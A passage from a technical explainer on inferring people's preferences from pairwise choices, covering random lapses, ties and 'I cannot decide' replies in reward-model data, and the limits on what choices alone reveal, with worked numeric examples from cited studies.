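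DOSE allows for errors by giving each person a separate choice consistency, β, but it has no lapse rate. Such a model can fit a slip on an easy question only by changing the preferences or lowering β. Take someone with β = 1 and λ = 0.2 who answers ten questions with a utility difference of 6 and gets one wrong. If the learner holds the preferences fixed, the best-fitting β is 0.37. It then predicts that this person will choose correctly 59% of the time when the utilities differ by 1, but the true figure is 68%. The learner therefore gives too little weight to the person's answers on moderately hard questions.

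### When the lapse rate is unknown

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answered at random. They reasoned that people make errors at a constant rate, which does not fall to zero when one video clip is far better than the other. Here λ = 0.1, so one answer can change the odds that a given clip is better by at most a factor of 19.

A learner can instead treat the lapse rate λ as unknown. Each candidate then combines a set of weights with a value of λ, and Bayes' rule updates both together. After a surprising answer, the learner raises the probability of candidates with different weights and of candidates that keep the previously favored weights but have a higher λ. Later answers show which explanation fits better.

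For the flipping channel, Tsiligkaridis, Sadler and Hero (2013) prove in *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* that a question can yield at most the expected capacity over the error rates that are still plausible. If every error rate from 0 to ½ is equally likely, the first question yields at most 0.28 bits. Of these, 0.19 are about the target. The other 0.09 connect the target with the error rate, so the learner can use them to judge how careful the person is once it knows the target.

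When answers are partly random, splitting the posterior in half is no longer the best strategy. Suppose half the probability is on thrifty, careful travellers who would choose the bus 98% of the time, and half is on time-minded, careless travellers who would choose the train 60% of the time. The question splits the posterior evenly, but the probability that the answer is "train" is only 31%. The information gain is largest when the two replies are equally likely, and that may require a different question.

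Learning λ takes many easy questions. Ten correct answers in a row are compatible, at the 95% level, with a lapse rate of about 0.5. Showing that λ is below 0.1 takes 59 easy questions without a mistake. Few people would answer that many, so the learner has to rely on its prior or on how often other people lapse.

A high estimate of λ can also result from a feature missing from the model, even if the person is not careless. A traveller with travel sickness may refuse a bus that is both faster and cheaper than the train. If the model contains only time and money, every such refusal looks like a lapse. Raising λ protects the estimated weights on time and money, but it also makes the learner ignore the answers that would have revealed the missing feature.

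### Smaller weights, often in the right direction

Suppose a learner ignores lapses but collects a great many answers. Let z be the first option's features minus the second's, and let a be the answer, which is +1 for the first option and −1 for the second. A standard fit of the Bradley-Terry model finds the weights for which the predicted average of a × z equals the observed average.

When the person answers at random, a is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever z is, so these answers add nothing to the average. Lapses therefore multiply the observed average by 1 − λ without changing its direction, and the fitted weights must be smaller to match it.

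If the questions are random and the differences in features follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, all the weights shrink by the same factor. With λ = 0.2 and scaled utility differences that have a standard deviation of 3, they shrink to a little over half their true size. The learner underestimates how decided the person is, but it still ranks every pair of options correctly. (How far the size of the weights can be separated from β at all is a further problem.)

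The random answers must favour neither option. A careless person who always presses the left button meets this condition if the designer randomises which option appears on the left. Someone who always chooses the cheaper option to save effort does not meet it, because those answers increase the estimated weight on money.

The direction can also be wrong if the questions are unbalanced. Suppose a traveller values an hour at €10, with β = 1, λ = 0.2 and a weight of 1 on each hour and on each €10. The learner asks many questions, some about trips that differ only by six hours and others about trips that differ only by €10.

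1. When the trips differ by six hours, the traveller chooses the faster one 89.8% of the time. The plain model needs a utility difference of ln(0.898/0.102) = 2.18 to explain this, or 0.36 per hour.
2. When they differ by €10, the traveller chooses the cheaper one 68.5% of the time. This implies a utility difference of ln(0.685/0.315) = 0.78 for €10.
3. The learner concludes that an hour is worth 0.36/0.78 of €10, or about €4.70.

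More answers of the same kind only make the learner more certain of this figure. Lapses distort the estimate more on easy questions, where the plain model predicts hardly any mistakes, so the estimated weight shrinks more for the feature that the learner tested with large differences.

An active learner tends to create this kind of imbalance. It chooses the size and direction of each difference according to what it has already learned, including from earlier lapses, so the resulting set of questions need not be symmetric. This does no harm if the model has the right lapse rate and features, because Bayes' rule gives the correct posterior however the learner selected the questions. But if the model is wrong, the best-fitting weights depend on which questions the learner asked. Mixing in random questions reduces this dependence and provides some easy questions from which to estimate λ.

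### Simulated mistakes

Researchers usually measure how much random answers harm the estimate by simulating people who make mistakes. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of simulated teachers that compare short clips of robot behaviour. One teacher, called Stoc, follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1. Another, called Mistake, picks the worse clip 10% of the time, which is equivalent to answering at random 20% of the time (a lapse rate of 0.2) and correctly otherwise.

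They tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms learned fairly efficiently from correct answers but often performed poorly with Stoc and Mistake. These results don't show whether Stoc's wavering or Mistake's lapses are worse in general, because Stoc's noise level depends on the units each task uses for reward.

Lee and colleagues also tried a correction called label smoothing, which they present as following Christiano's work. It treats each answer as 95% one way and 5% the other, and it helped only marginally. This resembles a 10% lapse rate but affects the estimate differently. Suppose the learner currently estimates a utility difference of 6 and receives an answer that contradicts it. Under the plain model, the answer pulls the estimate down with a force of 1.00 (the slope of the quantity that the fit minimises). Label smoothing reduces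 this force only to 0.95, while the lapse model with λ = 0.1 reduces it to 0.04. The poor result for label smoothing is therefore not evidence against the lapse model.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that label smoothing has little effect. With 30% of the answers reversed, the average score on the walking task was 425 with label smoothing and 431 without it. The paper's own method, which scored 741, discards answers that its current reward model considers improbable and reverses those given a probability below one in a thousand. This works when the improbable answers are mistakes, as they are in the simulation. With a person, the method could also reverse an answer that was the first sign of a preference the model had not learned.

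Even this method gets worse as mistakes become more common. The table shows its results with a fixed number of answers (500 for walking and 10,000 for pressing a button) beside the capacity of the corresponding flipping channel.

| Answers reversed | Capacity, bits per answer | Walking, average score | Button press, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 909 | 99.9% |
| 20% | 0.28 | 806 | 92% |
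| 30% | 0.12 | 493 | 39% |

Doubling the number of answers at the 30% error rate raised the walking score to 741 and the success rate to 80%. Both remained below their levels at the 10% error rate, which is unsurprising because each answer can carry less than a quarter as much information at 30% as at 10%.

Cheng and colleagues then recruited five students who knew nothing about robotics and told them only that the simulated robot should learn to do backflips. The students' answers disagreed with a reward formula written by experts nearly 40% of the time. Yet 100 answers were enough for the robot to learn to do several backflips in a row.

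If the students had answered wrongly at random 40% of the time, 100 answers could have carried at most about 3 bits, which seems far too little to teach a backflip. More likely, many disagreements were about clips of similar quality, or the students judged the clips by a reasonable standard that differed from the experts' formula. Calling all of these answers errors assumes that the formula is what the students should have wanted.

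### Asking the same people again

Repeating questions on different days can show how random people's answers are without assuming a correct answer. In their larger study, Boerstler and colleagues asked participants for 60 kidney decisions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, and the researchers varied the patients' positions and the order of the features. The analysis covers the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers.

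Boerstler and colleagues defined a person's stability on a pair as the share of their answers that matched their more frequent choice. Stability was at least 99% for three pairs on which almost everyone agreed, but between 86% and 88% for three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

On the easy pairs, people departed from their usual answer between 0.4% and 1% of the time, which puts the lapse rate λ at roughly 1% to 2%, well below the 10% that Christiano and colleagues assumed. But conditions were unusually favourable, because the researchers had removed sessions with failed attention checks and participants had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, where they could still change it.

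Most of the instability on the controversial pairs looks like wavering. People were more stable when the weights fitted to their own answers put the two patients further apart (correlation 0.43). They also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (on one pair, an average of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1), so haste is an unlikely cause. Few people seem to have been evenly undecided. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would have an average stability of 59%, but on each controversial pair only three or four people scored below 60%.

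Boerstler and colleagues also argue that people changed how they decided between sessions. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average. When the researchers replaced the person's answers with those of a perfectly consistent rule, the models agreed on 89%, so some disagreement would have occurred even if the person had been perfectly consistent.

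The nine-point gap is weaker evidence of change than it appears, because the consistent rule has no noise. A person with fixed weights who wavers on close pairs would also fall short of it. A better comparison would be a simulated person with fixed weights and a realistic amount of noise. The timing of the answers could also help distinguish wavering from change. If a person chooses the less favoured patient 14% of the time through wavering, two answers will disagree about 24% of the time, whether or not they come from the same session. If the person instead holds a different but settled view on 14% of days, answers from the same session will always agree. The study's stability figures combine repetitions within a session and across sessions.

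Models of two different people agreed on 73% of pairs, only slightly less than models of the same person from different sessions. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the models compared between people were fitted to all of a person's sessions, while those compared within a person were fitted to one session each. With less data, the single-session models would agree less even if nothing about the person had changed.

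Chapman and colleagues used ten DOSE questions to measure attitudes to risk and losses in a representative sample of 2,000 US adults, and ten more to measure patience. After a longer gap of about six months, 1,465 of them answered again. The correlation between the first and second estimates was 0.44 for risk aversion, 0.40 for loss aversion and 0.47 for patience. For standard methods in the same survey, which mostly ask people to fill in lists of choices, the correlations were between 0.20 and 0.33.

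The same people used both methods over the same six months, so real changes in preference cannot easily explain why DOSE did better. Some of the apparent instability under the standard methods must have been measurement error. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* reports that, in simulations, DOSE's estimates are about twice as accurate as those from established methods.

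A correlation of 0.44 is still low. If nobody's preferences had changed and the errors in the two surveys were independent, 56% of the variation in the estimates would be noise. That share would be smaller if some preferences did change. Two surveys are not enough to separate noise from change, but a series of surveys could be, because measurement error lowers the correlation equally at every interval, while gradual change lowers it more as the interval grows.

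Errors also hid a negative relationship between risk aversion and cognitive ability in the population. The correlation was −0.21 when risk aversion was measured with DOSE, but only −0.04 with the standard lists. The lists also showed a clear negative relationship among people whose DOSE answers were more consistent than the median. Choice consistency therefore identified people who gave noisy answers in other parts of the survey, including some whom response speed could not identify.

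For individuals, however, consistency was the least stable of the four quantities DOSE estimated, with a correlation of only 0.24 between the two surveys. Chapman and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of questions and to a design that focused on the other quantities. They suggest that letting DOSE repeat questions would measure consistency better. Ten questions can give a useful estimate of someone's attitude to risk, but they provide little basis for concluding that the person answers carelessly.

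## Forcing a choice or allowing "I cannot decide"

Suppose a traveller has no settled answer to 40% of a learner's questions and answers the rest correctly. If the learner forces a choice, the traveller flips a coin on those 40%. Half of the flips come out wrong, so the error rate is 20%. A reply to a question that splits the posterior evenly then carries 1 − h(0.2) = 0.28 bits. If the traveller can say "I cannot decide", 60% of the replies carry a full bit and the others carry nothing, so the average is 0.6 bits per reply.

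The traveller knows the same amount whether or not "I cannot decide" is allowed. Forced to choose, an undecided traveller flips a coin, and the learner must discount every reply because it cannot tell coin flips from real answers. The fraction of information lost grows with the share of undecided questions. When that share is 20%, allowing an honest third answer raises the information per question from 0.53 bits to 0.8. At 80%, it raises it from 0.03 to 0.2, about sevenfold. The learner also no longer needs to know how often the traveller is undecided, which is hard to estimate from forced answers.

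This calculation assumes that indecision is unrelated to the traveller's weights, as might be true if it depended only on how tired the traveller was. "I cannot decide" then gives the learner no information about the weights, like a lost message in what engineers call an erasure channel. The learner can discard such replies without biasing its estimate.

### When indecision means that the options are close

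People are usually undecided because of something about the options. Suppose an hour is worth between €0 and €64 to the traveller, with every value equally likely, and the traveller can't decide when a price is within €10.67 of that value but otherwise answers correctly. The question is whether an hour is worth more than €32. "Yes" means it is worth more than €42.67, "no" means less than €21.33, and "I cannot decide" means something in between. The three replies are equally likely and each removes two thirds of the range, so the reply carries log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, above the one-bit limit of a two-way answer. If the traveller had to choose and flipped a coin in the middle range, the reply would carry 0.67 bits.

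A question yields the full 1.58 bits only when the undecided band covers about a third of the remaining values. After the first reply, the remaining range is as wide as the band, so the next question has at most two possible replies and yields one bit.

The example also assumes that only closeness causes indecision and that the learner knows how close two options must be for the traveller to be undecided. If the traveller sometimes says "I cannot decide" because they are tired, a learner with these assumptions will rule out their true preferences, and would have done better to discard the reply.

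### How a third answer enters the likelihood

To learn from an "I cannot decide" answer, the learner needs a formula for how likely that answer is under each candidate set of weights. Two common formulas extend the Bradley-Terry model, one published by P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper in 1967 and the other by Roger Davidson in 1970.

Bıyık and colleagues used a version of the Rao-Kupper formula for the reply "about equal". With β = 1, it is

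P(choose x) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + u(y) − u(x)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(choose x) × P(choose y)

An option's utility now has to exceed the other's by more than δ before the person is more likely than not to choose it. Setting δ to zero gives the Bradley-Terry model. For the time-minded traveller, whose utilities are 2.6 for the train and 1.4 for the bus, δ = 1 gives a 55% chance of "train", 10% of "bus" and 35% of "about equal".

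The formula sets no sharp limit on the differences a person can perceive, although Bıyık and colleagues call δ the minimum perceivable difference. With δ = 1, a person shown two identical options says "about equal" only 46% of the time.

Davidson gave the tie its own score. If d is the utility difference u(x) − u(y), the scores are exp(d/2) for x, exp(−d/2) for y and a constant ν for a tie. The probability of each reply is its score divided by the sum of all three. The probability of a tie is therefore proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities of preferring x and preferring y. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that Davidson considered this property desirable. The Min-δ model of McElfresh and colleagues has the same form, except that it doubles d.

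The two formulas agree about identical options if ν = 1.72 and δ = 1, but they differ for options further apart:

| Utility difference | "About equal", Rao-Kupper | "About equal", Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 46% |
| 1.2 | 35% | 42% |
| 3 | 10% | 27% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 8% |

A tie is therefore stronger evidence under Rao-Kupper that the utilities are close. But both formulas treat every tie as evidence of closeness, whether the person was indifferent between two similar options or struggled to choose between two very different ones.

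In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, simulated users who could answer "about equal" chose the worse option less often, and the robot learned faster. The improvement may come partly from fewer mistakes and partly from the information in the extra reply. The learner can also estimate δ separately for each person, and Bıyık and colleagues found that this caused no trouble in practice. But the simulated users chose their answers using the same formula the learner assumed, and the real participants in the project could not answer "about equal".

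### Third answers from real people

Holladay, Javdani and colleagues (2016), in *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise*, let people answer that they were unsure. Their method, CLAUS (Comparison Learning Algorithm for Uncertain Situations), learns a cost function, which is a utility with the sign reversed. It assumes a person is unsure when the costs of two options differ by less than some margin ε. The likelihood of the unsure reply follows a bell curve in the cost difference, with its peak at zero and a width of ε.

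People differ in ε, so each of the learner's hypotheses pairs a cost function with a value of ε. CLAUS groups all hypotheses that share a cost function, then chooses the questions that should best separate the groups. It assigns no value to questions that would only reveal ε, which reflects how sensitive the person is to small differences.

In the user study, people judged which of two lines was longer. Holladay and colleagues chose this task because the correct cost function was known, so they could check the answers. CLAUS needed fewer questions than methods that forced a choice, and it was nearly as accurate. The researchers also suspected the wording of the third button would matter, so they considered both "I am not sure" and "About Equal".

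Comparing line lengths is a favourable test of the threshold model, because almost the only possible reason for being unsure is that the lines are close in length. The study supports the model for differences that are hard to see, but leaves open how it performs when a person sees the difference clearly and cannot weigh it.

*Comparison Based Learning from Weak Oracles* (Kazemi, 2018) assumes that a person answers only when quite sure. The learner tries to find an item the person has in mind, such as a picture in a database, by asking which of two items is more like it. In this model, the person declines to answer instead of making a mistake, so the learner doesn't need to repeat questions. Two search methods provably find the item in a number of comparisons close to the entropy of the learner's starting probabilities, which is 10 bits for 1,024 equally likely items. The guarantee depends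 on people being right when they are sure, but a traveller who misreads a fare, for example, is usually quite sure of the wrong answer.

### Separate thresholds for indifference and conflict

None of these models distinguishes indifference from a hard dilemma. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish the two by keeping the reasons for each option separate. They suppose that a person has several weighted priorities, which can favor different options. (Some priorities concern a system's decisions as a whole, which causes a separate problem.) In the simplest version, each priority is one feature.

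For any pair of options, the model adds up the weighted advantages of the first option to get the support for it, and does the same for the second. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two sums. Flanigan and Si also use their total:

1. If the total support is below an indifference threshold, the person is indifferent.
2. If the total is high enough but the difference is less than a certain fraction of it, the person is in conflict. This fraction is the conflict threshold.
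3. Otherwise, the person prefers the option with more support.

Suppose features run from 0 to 1 and both thresholds are 0.25. The table shows three cases where a train is better than a bus on time and worse on money by the same amount.

| Weights (time, money) | Advantage of each option | Support for train | Support for bus | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Prefers train |
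| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.225 | Conflict |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Indifferent |

Replies are noisy versions of these states, except for indifference, which the simulated person always reports correctly. With β = 10, the person in conflict reports the conflict 53% of the time, says "train" 32% of the time, and says "bus" 15% of the time. If both thresholds are zero, indecision disappears and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

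Flanigan and Si still add the weighted priorities into one overall utility, but they use it only as a yardstick. They don't claim that the person most prefers the option that maximises it, since someone in conflict may have no most preferred option.

To show that indecision occurs, Flanigan and Si examined transcripts of earlier interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices between kidney patients. One participant, choosing between giving 10 more years to a patient with a dependent and 20 more years to a patient without one, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si looked for five signs of indecision: explicit statements of difficulty, self-correction, going back and forth, long hedging and discomfort at having to choose. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 interviews. In 8 interviews, they found signs on at least two of the three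 choices.

This is good evidence that the choices were hard, but weaker evidence that people could not make them. Someone who says "I think maybe" or weighs both patients aloud may still reach a firm answer. The interviews also don't show how often the same people would have chosen "I cannot decide" if it had been offered.

### What forced answers do to the learned weights

Flanigan and Si then simulated what happens when undecided people have to choose. Each simulated decision offered five candidates with five random features. The researchers drew 40 sets of true weights, most of them concentrated on one or two features. For each question, the learner drew 50 random pairs and used the one with the highest information gain. It assumed the Bradley-Terry model with β = 10 and stopped when its estimate settled.

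The simulated people followed that model whenever they had a preference. When they were undecided (determined with both thresholds at 0.25), they used one of three habits. Some flipped a coin. Others decided lexicographically, looking only at the most heavily weighted feature on which the candidates differed. The rest chose the candidate more like themselves.

The researchers measured the harm as regret, the utility lost by acting on the learned weights instead of the true ones. Average regret is expressed as a share of the typical gap between the best and the worst candidate. Worst-case regret is the largest possible loss on a single decision, expressed as a share of the largest possible gap.

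| Habit when undecided | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5% | 21% |
| Lexicographic | 1.1% | 17% |
| Self-similar | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small even though the weights are clearly wrong. The errors in the five weights add up to between 14% and 24% of the maximum possible error, compared with almost none for people who kept following the Bradley-Terry model. Most random decisions have a fairly clear best candidate, and slightly wrong weights still rank it first. Real catalogues, in which the faster train usually costs more, probably contain more decisions that depend on the exact weights.

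Each habit distorted the learned weights differently. Lexicographic answers exaggerated the weight of the most important feature in 38 of 40 runs, by 0.13 on average. Self-similar answers shifted the weights towards the person's own features in 35 of 40. Coin flips did not shift the weights in a consistent direction, but they still made their proportions less accurate. The learner took β as known and required the weights to add up to one, so it could not account for the extra randomness by shrinking all the weights together.

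A modest error in the estimated weights can cause a sizable loss in the worst case. Suppose the true weights are 0.8 for time and 0.2 for money, but the learner estimates 0.9 and 0.1. It will then choose a train that is faster by just over a ninth of the full range of times, even if that train is more expensive by the full range of prices. Under the true weights, this choice loses about 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1/9 = 0.11, or 11% of the largest possible gap.

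The self-similar habit is the most worrying of the three, because the learner would treat a bias in how people break ties as part of their values. A kidney allocation system that learned this bias would favour patients who resemble the people who answered the questions. However, Flanigan and Si chose these habits for illustration and did not estimate how common they are.

### What the learner gains from reported indecision

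In a second simulation, people could report their indecision. One learner used these reports with separate replies for indifference and conflict, and another used a single reply for both. A third dropped undecided replies and applied the Bradley-Terry model to the rest. For comparison, a fourth learner received forced answers from ideal people, who followed the Bradley-Terry model on every question however undecided they were. With both thresholds at 0.4, the results were as follows:

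| | Total error in the weights, 100 questions | Average regret, 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reports used, two kinds | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Ideal forced choice | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Undecided replies dropped | 0.34 | 1.8% |

The learner that used the reports had an error below 0.05 after about 25 questions, which a real person might be willing to answer. It did almost as well when it also had to learn the thresholds. Giving indifference and conflict separate buttons barely changed how fast it learned, although the distinction may still matter to someone who wants to know what the reply meant.

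Dropping undecided replies did badly for two reasons. Each dropped reply still uses up a question, and the remaining replies are a biased sample. The person with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 in the earlier table says "train" in 68% of their decided replies, while the Bradley-Terry model predicts 62% from the same weights. The learner therefore overestimates the train's advantage by about half, and collecting more such data does not correct this. With both thresholds at 0.6, its error after 100 questions was 0.62, compared with 0.012 for the learner that used the undecided replies.

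Ideal forced choice did better only at the highest thresholds, where people were undecided about almost everything. Nearly every honest report was then "I cannot decide", which revealed little, while the forced answers of ideal people were still right more often than wrong. Flanigan and Si consider this the least plausible setting for forced choice, because people who are almost always undecided would have to resolve their indecision without any bias.

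### How much of the gain would survive with real people

The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that people report indifference without error. For example, if a train is better by 0.4 on time, a bus is better by 0.1 on money, and w is the weight on time, the total support is 0.1 + 0.3w. This is below the indifference threshold of 0.25 exactly when w is below 0.5, so an answer of "indifferent" means that w is below 0.5, and any other answer means that it is not. By changing the amounts, the learner can keep halving the range of possible weights, as it could with an infallible traveller. Forced answers under the Bradley-Terry model never give this certainty, and the error in the estimated weight shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions.

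The comparison thus gives one learner some perfectly reliable information and the other none. Combining the two undecided replies into one removes only part of this advantage, because a decided reply still proves that the total is above the threshold. Flanigan and Si tested a learner that did not know the form of the noise, and it learned equally fast, but the people it questioned still reported indifference without error. A fairer test would make those reports noisy too.

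The thresholds also imply frequent indecision. In this setup, a person who cares about a single feature would be indifferent between the two options in 64% of random pairs at a threshold of 0.4, and in 96% at 0.8. In the first kidney study by McElfresh and colleagues, people chose to flip a coin on 30% of questions.

Flanigan and Si point out that people may overuse the option to avoid the effort of deciding. The earlier example with the price of €32 shows roughly how much this would matter. As before, the traveller is undecided whenever the value of an hour lies in the middle third of the range, but now they also say "I cannot decide" on some share of the questions they could have answered. The table compares the information per reply, in bits, with what forced choice would yield. The forced-choice yield depends on whether a traveller without the "I cannot decide" button would make the effort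 to answer those questions or press something at random. In both cases, the traveller flips a coin when truly undecided.

| Answerable questions skipped | Third answer allowed | Forced, makes the effort | Forced, presses at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 1.05 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.13 |

If forcing a choice makes people think, it works better than offering an "I cannot decide" button when the button would lead them to skip more than about 44% of the questions they could answer. If forcing a choice only makes people answer at random, offering the button is always better.

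These figures assume the learner knows how often people skip. A learner that treats every "I cannot decide" as real indecision does much worse. At a skipping rate of 20%, 29% of those replies come from travellers outside the middle third, and each one makes the learner rule out the traveller's true preference.

Attention checks can also reveal skipping. If one trip is both much faster and much cheaper, neither indifference nor conflict is possible in Flanigan and Si's model, so "I cannot decide" must have another cause. But someone who skips only questions that look hard would pass these checks.

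A learner can also estimate a tendency to stay silent. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) does this for language models that compare documents, such as cover letters, and name the features on which they differ. When the model doesn't mention a feature, that suggests the two letters are similar in that respect, but the model rarely mentions some features at all. The formula therefore includes a separate number for how readily the model mentions each feature. A similar term for each person would keep the learner from mistaking a habit of skipping comparisons for many near-ties.

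How often people skip probably depends on their incentives. "Don't know" was rare in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, where the answers affected which gambles participants later received. An annotator paid per comparison has less reason to be careful. The benefit of allowing "I cannot decide" also depends on which questions are asked. Flanigan and Si's learner chose a mix of questions that people could and could not decide, and a fixed questionnaire might contain too few of either kind.

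### Ties in reward models

The data used to train reward models usually records a winner and a loser for each comparison. If annotators can declare ties, developers can drop the ties, pick a winner at random or use a model that includes ties. Suppose the true utility difference is 1.2. The table shows what a plain Bradley-Terry fit would estimate from unlimited answers to that one comparison, depending on which tie formula describes the annotators (again with δ = 1 and ν = 1.72).

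| Treatment of ties | Rao-Kupper annotators | Davidson annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.71 | 1.20 |
| Pick a winner at random | 0.97 | 0.64 |

Breaking ties at random makes preferences look weaker than they are. Dropping ties doesn't distort their strength if Davidson's model is right, because the ratio between the probabilities of the other two replies stays the same, but under the Rao-Kupper model it makes preferences look stronger than they are.

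Jinsong Liu, Dongdong Ge and Ruihao Zhu analysed this kind of bias in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024). They fitted a Bradley-Terry model with ties and proposed a way to reduce the bias in measured preference strength that comes from leaving ties out. Accounting for ties helped in their experiments, and they expect datasets with human-labelled ties to improve the results significantly.

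*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* applies both tie formulas to direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Training widens the gap between the two responses' implied rewards when one wins and narrows it when they tie. Under Rao-Kupper with δ = 1, a tie pulls an estimated difference of 3 towards zero with a force of 0.86, almost as strongly as a win for the lower-rated response would under the plain model.

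*Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also uses a tie model for video, training a Tencent reward model with a "Bradley-Terry-with-Ties" objective. But the overall training formula it gives contains only winners and losers, and it describes its data as pairs of preferred and rejected videos. In 12,000 of the pairs, a real video is paired with a generated one and counts as preferred by design, so no annotator could be undecided.

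Collecting more tie labels would not by itself show whether annotators found the replies equally good or could not decide between them. An annotator may be torn between a blunt, accurate reply and a gentle one that leaves something out. If the only third option is "tie", they may choose it because they have no rate at which gentleness makes up for missing information. Training will pull the two rewards together, and the model will learn such a rate anyway.

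## What choices alone cannot reveal

More answers make an estimate more precise only if they depend on the quantity the learner is estimating. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited answers of a given kind would determine it. Even if the learner asked the time-minded traveller every possible comparison question thousands of times and had the exact frequency of each answer, it could not determine some important aspects of the traveller's values.

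### Strong preferences or careful choices

In the Bradley-Terry model, choices depend only on the product of β and the weights. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with β = 1 give the train a 77% chance of being chosen over the bus, and so do weights of 1.6 and 0.4 with β = 0.5. The two settings also give the same probabilities for every other comparison. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish a traveller with moderate preferences from one who cares twice as much but whose choices are half as sensitive to those preferences.

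Learners usually settle this by convention. Flanigan and Si, for example, require the weights to add up to one. The convention doesn't change how options rank, and an hour is worth €40 under either description. But the size of the fitted weights doesn't measure how much someone cares. If the weights from an evening session are half the size of the morning's, the traveller may have become less concerned about the trip or just more tired.

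Assuming a single β can also distort the ratio between weights. Suppose the traveller answers questions about time alone with β = 1, but questions about money alone with β = 0.5, perhaps because the fares are hard to read. A learner that assumes one β will halve the weight on money and estimate that an hour is worth €80 instead of €40. Questions that trade time against money avoid this error, because the price the traveller accepts exactly half the time is €40 whatever β is.

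That price is still only as good as another assumption, which is that the noise is symmetric.

### Choosing the worse option most of the time

In one reading of the Bradley-Terry model, a person choosing between two options feels the true difference in utility plus a random error, and picks whichever option feels better. The errors are symmetric around zero, so the option chosen more often is also better on average.

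Without symmetry, the option a person picks more often can be worse on average. Suppose the felt difference between x and y is +1 (in favour of x) with probability 0.6 and −2 (in favour of y) with probability 0.4. The person picks x 60% of the time, but the average difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so y is better on average.

Repeating the question without limit would reveal only the 60%. If the −2 were −1, the person would choose exactly the same way, but the average would be +0.2. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) write that choice frequencies reveal no preference at all without assumptions about the noise, a point they describe as well known but rarely stated. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) likewise concludes that choice frequencies imply nothing about the average. Asking about other options doesn't help, because the errors may be distributed differently for each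 pair.

Noise in choices can easily be asymmetric. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues consider a choice between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery that pays 20 with probability 1/20 and otherwise nothing. The person values an amount m at m^α, where α describes their attitude to risk and varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 across occasions. They take the lottery whenever α is above 1, which is 40% of the time. Yet the lottery's utility is higher by 0.05 on average, because its advantage when α is high is larger than its disadvantage when α is low. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that the person prefers the sure payment.

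### Whether the average is the true preference

The analyst would not obviously be wrong. If the +1 and the −2 are misperceptions of one fixed difference, their average equals the true difference only if the errors average to zero. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues build this into their definition of noise. One could just as well define noise so that errors in each direction are equally frequent, which also fits the choices but makes x the preferred option.

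The variation may instead reflect real changes of mood. Suppose a traveller slightly prefers the train to the bus on six days in ten, by 1 unit, and strongly prefers the bus on the other four, by 2 units. Over ten days, always taking the bus would leave the traveller better off than always taking the train by 4 × 2 − 6 × 1 = 2 units. A system that has to buy a season ticket could reasonably go by this average and choose the bus. A system that books one trip at a time should ask on the day, because the traveller has a clear preference every morning and on most mornings it is for the train.

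Averaging utilities over moods also requires a common scale, which choices don't supply. In the lottery example, multiplying all the utilities in one mood by the same positive number changes none of the choices made in that mood, but it changes how much that mood counts in the average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' formula gives the sure payment a utility of 1 in every mood. If winning 20 has a utility of 1 in every mood instead, the person makes the same choices, but the "true" preference reverses and the average favours the sure payment by about 0.05.

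Alós-Ferrer and colleagues focus on the average because in their model it equals the difference in underlying utility, and they see no obvious reason to care about other summaries. This is reasonable if a person has a stable preference but perceives it unreliably. But if a person is conflicted and favors time on one occasion and money on the next, the average represents a compromise they haven't made.

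### Values or irrationality

Noise is only one way for choices to depart from values. People also have biases, which can push in the same direction every time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether behaviour could ever separate the two. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Two things produce a person's behaviour: a reward function, which describes what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and contains all the person's biases.
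2. The learner observes only the behaviour. To be generous, suppose it knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.
3. Every reward function fits this behaviour when combined with a suitable planner. One such planner ignores the values and always produces the observed actions. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no values.
4. Science often faces many theories that fit the data, and the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Here, the simplicity of an explanation is the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.
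5. Any reward function and planner that fit will generate the behaviour, so together they can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Some absurd combinations are almost exactly that simple.
6. A sensible account of someone's values and biases contains a great deal of further information, so it is more complex.
7. A learner that prefers simplicity will therefore favour an absurd explanation over the sensible one.

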